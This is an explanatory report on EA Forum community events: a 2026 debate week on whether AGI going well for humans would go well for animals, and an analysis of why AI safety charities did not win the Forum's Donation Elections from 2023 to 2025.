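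CEA vetoed the top two topics in the vote. Tremlett had warned voters that CEA might veto a topic for legal or practical reasons, though he thought this very unlikely. On 2 March, he announced the vetoes and said he could share little about the internal discussions. He added that he and Sarah Cheng thought the movement should have these conversations, and that CEA might be able to run one of the two debates later in the year.

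Andrew Roxby replied that the Forum's own policy is not to prohibit content for being political. He thought that vetoing the community's favourite topics without giving a reason could damage its discussion norms and its members' trust in one another's good faith. His complaint seems fair, especially about the AI policy proposal. Tremlett had warned voters that the democracy proposal would need active moderation and that he might disqualify it, but he gave no such warning about the AI one. CEA may have had good reasons that it couldn't publish, but users couldn't judge them.

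### From "sentient beings" to "animals"

Kevin Xia had proposed the surviving topic because he wanted to know whether ordinary AI safety work helps animals as much as work aimed at them directly. Tremlett offered three drafts and asked users to help with the wording. One was that even aligned superintelligence would be bad for animals without extra work on their behalf. The user titotal objected that "aligned superintelligence" assumes a particular view of how AI will develop, and preferred "AGI going well". EdoArad suggested leaving out digital minds, which had already had their own week, and asking about the world instead of about what EAs should do. Tremlett agreed with that aim, saying that ideally people would settle a crux first and only then realise that it should affect their priorities.

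Tremlett first announced the statement with "probably" in it because he thought nobody should agree with an unqualified prediction, but he dropped the word after Zach objected to a 70% threshold. Another user asked for a scale of likelihood, but Tremlett replied in *AGI & Animals Debate Week* that the Forum's polls don't work well with questions.

The final version of the statement was "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". In *AGI & Animals*, Tremlett (2026) left voters to define "AGI" and "goes well". The threshold was still causing confusion at the end of the week. Michael Dickens put the chance at about 70% and wondered whether that meant he had to vote in the exact middle.

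### Would animals share in the benefits?

The most common argument for disagreeing was that industrial technology has made people much richer but has also made factory farming possible. One voter, Adam Kruger, had slightly agreed because he hoped AGI would speed up the development of meat grown from cells, but he moved to slight disagreement after considering this history. Erich Grunewald thought the pattern could reverse. He argued that people's values towards animals have improved and that the cost of acting on them should fall, because there is much more room to improve meat substitutes than meat.

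Several voters feared that an AGI aligned with today's human values would make those values permanent, including our indifference to most animals. Whether this counts against the statement depends on what "goes well for humans" means. Lee Wall, a guest at the week's symposium, thought locking in current values would itself be a bad outcome for humans, and so expected people to disagree over definitions without noticing.

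Cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, could help farmed animals without changing anyone's values. Hannah McKay of the research organisation Rethink Priorities argued against counting on it in the highest-karma post on the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* page. In *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, Tremlett (2026) shared a summary of the debate by the AI model Claude. According to the summary, McKay reasoned that regulators, politicians and consumers could each stop cultivated meat, so it is unlikely to get past all of them even if AGI solves the technical problems. Wall thought that such barriers would erode in the long run. He put the chance that factory farming would be gone a century after AGI at over 85%, though he expected that it might get worse first.

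Most animals are wild, so even the end of farming would not help them. Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, was thinking particularly of wild animals when he estimated a 30% chance that AGI going well for humans would also go well for animals. According to Claude's summary, his main reason was the risk of locking in current values. AGI might let us reduce disease and hunger in nature, but people might also take ecosystems to other planets and multiply the suffering in them.

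Symposium guest Jo thought this last possibility could outweigh everything else. He put the chance that a rogue AGI would spread animals to other planets at 0.1% or less, and thought a human-friendly AGI was at least ten times as likely to do it. He expected either kind to be good for animals in most scenarios, but thought the rare bad scenarios were so much worse that human-friendly AGI would be worse for animals than rogue AGI on average. Tremlett suggested that only the most capable AIs could transform a planet, and that those would also be the hardest to align, so most of the AIs that did it might be rogue. Jo thought this could undermine his estimate, and said he wouldn't base decisions on the estimate anyway.

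Jim Buhler went further and argued that nobody should base decisions on any answer. He thought that there are important considerations on both sides, that we have surely missed some, and that there is little reason to think we weigh them better than chance. He also pointed out that we can't count the end of factory farming as a benefit of AI safety, because a misaligned AI that killed or disempowered us would probably end it too. His argument is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but EAs may not be able to avoid relying on some assumption, since they still have to decide whether to fund work on AI and animals.

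Aidan Kankyoku thought they should, even though he put the chance that things would go well for animals at 70%, more than twice Eckerström Liedholm's figure. He considered the remaining risk too large to leave to ordinary alignment work, and argued that animal welfare and AI alignment are now part of one movement to make AI go well. Tremlett found it very helpful that Kankyoku framed the question as whether to work on AI specifically for animals or trust that efforts to align it with humans will take care of animals too.

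In the symposium, Tremlett questioned aligning AI directly to animal-friendly values because he thought our current values were probably wrong. He preferred an AI that humans can correct, which would give us time to improve our values. Alistair Stewart, another guest, worried that whoever controlled such an AI might never allow that improvement. Tremlett granted that he hadn't thought enough about this.

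### What users wrote and how they voted

Users wrote 18 posts for the week. In *Best of*, Tremlett picked out posts by McKay, Buhler, Eckerström Liedholm and Kankyoku, and Dickens's list of ways to help animals as AI transforms the world. Dickens had written a post for every day of the week, and Tremlett chose the list because much of the debate had neglected what people could do. He said the selection was his own opinion and that he had almost certainly missed some good posts.

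He again published the final vote as an image. Steven Rouk, a voter who had leaned towards disagreement, saw a slight majority against the statement and a lot of uncertainty. He noticed one cluster of people who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and a large gap where people who mostly agreed would have been. Some votes may be in the wrong place, because for the first few hours the slider had no labels to show which end meant agreement. Votes in the middle are also hard to interpret. Buhler chose 0%, the midpoint between agreement and disagreement, to say that we shouldn't believe either the statement or its opposite, while Wildeford voted somewhere in the middle to hedge between two readings of the statement.

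## How have AI safety organisations fared in the Forum's Donation Election?

No AI safety organisation won a share of the Donation Election's fund in 2023, 2024 or 2025, though some came close.

The election is part of Giving Season, a series of events about donating that runs from November to the end of the year. The 2025 season began with a week on funding strategy, followed by Marginal Funding Week, when organisations post what they would do with extra money. Organisations of any size, working on any cause, can take part in Marginal Funding Week, according to *Marginal Funding Week 2025* (2025), and only those that do can stand in the election. Candidates also need charitable status in the UK or US, or a sponsor that has it, because CEA has to be able to pay them. Tremlett invites charities and accepts entries through an open call, but users can't nominate candidates.

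### How the count works

*Donation Election 2025* (2025) limits voting to people who had a Forum account on 24 October, a month before voting opened. Voters don't have to donate, and they can rank as many candidates as they like and change their ranking until voting closes. The count starts with first choices. The candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot. This continues until three candidates remain, and they split the fund in proportion to their votes.

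Suppose 20 people vote on four charities, with $10,000 in the fund:

| Charity | First choices | Votes after D drops out | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | $3,684 |
| B | 6 | 6 | $3,158 |
| C | 4 | 6 | $3,158 |
| D | 3 | – | – |

Two of D's voters ranked C next. The third ranked nobody else, so that ballot has no effect on the split.

Several users objected that this method can eliminate a charity that nearly everyone likes. If all 17 other voters had put D second, D would still drop out first, because a second choice isn't counted until the first choice has been eliminated. Yet D would beat A head to head by 13 votes to 7, and would beat B and C by more.

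In the comments on *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), one critic reported recounting that year's ballots using every preference voters had expressed. The same three charities won. The Shrimp Welfare Project moved from third to first, but it beat Rethink Priorities, the official leader, by only 50.3% to 49.7%. The critic suggested giving each winner about a third of the money, which is close to the official split of 37%, 32% and 31%. The flaw is real, but in 2024 it moved fairly little money and didn't keep an AI safety charity from winning.

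The Forum user Jason thought the full ranking mattered more than the three winners, because it could show donors which charities to look at again. But voters don't always rank charities by their true preferences. The Forum shows a running total once 100 people have voted, and the rules allow tactical voting. A user can move a charity in fourth place to the top of their ballot to help it win a share of the money, even if they prefer another.

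### Three elections

| Year | Voters | Fund | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | $34,856 | Rethink Priorities ($12,848), Charity Entrepreneurship's Incubated Charities Fund ($11,351), Animal Welfare Fund ($10,657) |
| 2024 | 485 | $25,599 | Rethink Priorities ($9,484), EA Animal Welfare Fund ($8,271), Shrimp Welfare Project ($7,844) |
| 2025 | 314 | $15,213 | EA Animal Welfare Fund ($6,694), Shrimp Welfare Project ($4,260), Against Malaria Foundation ($4,260) |

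Tremlett ran the elections of 2024 and 2025. He had just joined CEA when the 2023 election began, and his colleague Lizka (2023) announced how voting would work in *Donation Election*. Voters that year divided points among the candidates instead of ranking them, though the weakest candidate still dropped out in each round.

The fund shrank each year. In 2025 it included up to $5,000 in matching money from CEA, and *Donation Election Fund* promised users a debate week of their choice if the total passed $15,000. Tremlett (2025) noted in *Donation Election 2025 Winners* that the total passed this mark just in time. Only 44 people had donated.

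Rethink Priorities, which won twice, does some work on AI, but its wins shouldn't count as wins for AI safety. It also studies global health and animal welfare, and the Forum's candidate lists for 2024 and 2025 put it under "Meta– or mixed". The three projects in its 2024 candidate summary were about shrimp, pesticides that cause insects less suffering, and the overlap of health and climate change. The results post listed three more projects that donations could fund, including a $60,000 survey of American attitudes to AI sentience, which is closer to AI welfare than to AI safety.

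Rethink Priorities' broad range of work probably helped it win. In 2024 only 32 voters ranked it first, and four of the other five charities that lasted longest had more first-place votes. But it gained votes as other charities were eliminated. When the Against Malaria Foundation was eliminated, 27 of its votes passed to Rethink Priorities and 21 to the other two winners combined. Jason had noticed this advantage during the voting. Voters whose favourite health or AI charity has been eliminated can still hope that a group working on many causes will spend some of the money on theirs.

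### The AI safety candidates

In 2023 the strongest candidate focused largely on AI safety was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce AI and other long-term risks. It received 10% of the initial points, second only to Rethink Priorities, one of the three winners. The other two winners each started with 9% but gained more as the field narrowed, and the Fund was the last candidate to drop out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works specifically on AI risk, started with 3% and dropped out about halfway through.

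The Forum listed these candidates under AI safety in the next two elections. The requests come from *Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election (2024)* (Tremlett, 2024) and *Meet the Candidates* (2025). ChatGPT wrote the 2024 summaries, which Tremlett told readers to treat with some scepticism, and GPT-5 helped with the 2025 summaries.

| Year | Candidate | Work | What extra money would buy |
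|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MATS Research | Trains AI safety researchers | One more scholar for each $35,000 |
| 2024 | Apart Research | AI safety research | A website for $7,000–25,000, conference travel for $20,000 and research for $15,000–30,000 |
| 2024 | PIBBSS | Compares natural and artificial systems | Three-month fellowships at about $20,000 each, or up to $3m of growth over 18 months |
| 2024 | Whylome | Scientific research | Consultants and assistants |
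| 2024 | The Midas Project | Campaigns for responsible AI development | $119,000 to keep going and grow until mid-2025 |
| 2024 | PauseAI US | Campaigns for a global pause in frontier AI development | $260,000 a year for salaries, plus protests and running costs |
| 2025 | MATS Research | As above | One more fellow for each $40,800 |
| 2025 | Apart Research | Hackathons and research fellowships | From $1,000 for one participant to $100,000 for an engineer |
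| 2025 | Forethought | Research on AI-enabled coups, digital rights and the governance of space | $3.9m to hire researchers and operate until June 2027 |

Some candidates in other categories also worked on AI. In 2025 they included Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which had made grants on AI and nuclear risk, and Sentinel, which watches for early signs of global catastrophes.

PauseAI US did best of the 2024 group. It was one of the top three runners-up, appearing on 166 ballots and ranking first on 43. Two of the winners, Rethink Priorities and the Shrimp Welfare Project, ranked first on fewer ballots but appeared on about 250 each. MATS was among the runners-up on 29 November, four days before voting closed, but wasn't in the final six.

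The announcement of the 2025 result lists only the winners. Partway through the voting, one user listed Forethought among the six leaders, alongside the Animal Welfare Fund and the Against Malaria Foundation. The Shrimp Welfare Project wasn't on that list but was among the winners, so the top six at that stage weren't a reliable guide to the result.

### Do voters think others will pay for AI safety?

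Many voters wanted to support work that large funders neglect. In the *Donation Election Discussion Thread* that Tremlett (2024) opened, Abraham Rowe explained that his top three charities, all working on shrimp, insects or wild animals, couldn't get money from Open Philanthropy. In the following year's *Donation Election Discussion Thread*, a voter who works on reducing existential risk chose animal charities because AI safety and biosecurity seemed relatively well funded. The user who had listed Forethought among the leaders ranked it below three other contenders, doubting that an extra dollar for AI safety would do much good.

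Open Philanthropy's heavy spending on AI safety and the available data on EA grants lend some support to these voters' view. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) describes AI and other longtermist work as squeezing funding for global health in 2025, though its figures for that year are a rough estimate. One commenter found that grants fell between 2022 and 2024 by 23% for animal welfare, 13% for longtermist work and 9% for global health.

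PauseAI US, an AI safety group that said it had no large funders, did well in the election, which suggests that voters did not simply dislike AI safety. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, its director, Holly Elmore, wrote that Open Philanthropy refused to fund it for political reasons. She argued that a small prize could help a new organisation survive, while the Animal Welfare Fund would carry on without it. Several voters gave its lack of funding as a reason to support it. Sarah Cheng, who then ran the Forum, was generally a bit sceptical of a pause but made the group her top choice, partly because it would struggle to raise money elsewhere.

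Still, voters can't have cared only about funding gaps. The Shrimp Welfare Project won in 2025 while reporting that existing donors would cover its core plans, so its supporters must have believed it could do a lot of good by expanding. One 2025 voter reasoned similarly about AI, choosing Forethought and MATS because AI might become powerful enough to overturn the assumptions behind work on every other cause.

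### Did the candidates share supporters?

A charity also needs votes from people whose first choice has dropped out, and AI safety supporters may have been too divided to supply them. Kenneth Diao ranked PauseAI highly but left out every other AI group because he didn't trust them to want slower AI development. Among the 44 people who ranked every charity in 2024, ten put PauseAI US last, twice as many as for any other candidate. Those voters were a small and unusual group, but their rankings suggest that some people who care about AI safety thought a campaign for a pause would do harm.

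Animal charities seem to have kept more votes within their cause. The Arthropoda Foundation funds research on insect and crustacean welfare. After it dropped out, Jason estimated from the standings that about half of its votes had gone to the Shrimp Welfare Project and most of the rest to Wild Animal Initiative and Rethink Priorities.

In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had enough initial points to win a prize but missed out because the voting rule eliminated candidates one by one. In 2024, the rule probably helped PauseAI US, because each round counted only first choices and PauseAI US had devoted supporters, though fewer than the winners had. A method that used everyone's full ranking would have given more weight to the voters who ranked it near the bottom.

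### Who stood and who voted?

AI safety had fewer candidates than animal welfare or global health. In 2024 it had six of the 39 listed, against 16 for animals and nine for global health. In 2025 it had three, against 18 and 17. This wouldn't matter much if supporters had a strong candidate to unite behind, but the AI safety candidate that came closest each year didn't stand in the next election. The Long-Term Future Fund was absent in 2024, and PauseAI US in 2025.

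In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore wrote that she had been invited to stand, so the rules on charitable status don't explain PauseAI's absence. She said she didn't have time because her father was dying, and that the election wasn't a high enough priority to squeeze in. In 2024 she had spent a lot of time answering demanding questions and had hoped that EAs would come to understand PauseAI, but she no longer thought it worth trying to persuade them.

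Some candidates may have lost a few votes because of a technical fault in 2024. When voting opened, the portal could show each voter only 30 charities and left out the rest at random. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ranked AI charities, said he would have put The Midas Project around fifth but couldn't find it. Tremlett announced a fix the next day and asked people to consider voting again.

The voters were also a small, self-selected group. Six weeks before the 2024 election, Forum users had leaned heavily towards animals in the debate about animal welfare and global health. Jason worried that animal charities were better at getting their supporters to vote, having seen them claim money faster than others in a different community funding event. The minimum account age keeps out people who join just to vote, but a charity can still remind existing users to take part. The rules forbid organised block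 voting. In 2025, Tremlett cancelled some votes after a user reported block voting, which changed the ranking only slightly.

Jason suggested looking separately at voters with at least 1,000 or 2,000 karma to see whether regular contributors agreed with everyone else. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much turnout affected the result. But AI safety had a substantial minority of supporters in 2023, when 47% of voters gave some points to candidates working on catastrophic risks or the long-term future. Those candidates received 22% of all points, more than global health did.

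### What a prize was worth

Even a winner's share would have funded little of what the AI safety groups wanted. The $4,260 that went to each of the joint runners-up in 2025 would have covered about a tenth of the cost of one MATS fellow. Candidates could hope to raise more from readers' direct donations. CEA estimated that organisations posting during the 2024 season raised between $130,000 and $150,000 as a result, more than five times what the election paid out that year (Tremlett, 2025, *Giving Season 2025 Announcement*). PauseAI US received some of these donations from people who had read the discussion. Elmore thought they made the effort worthwhile financially, but wasn't sure it had been the best use of her time.
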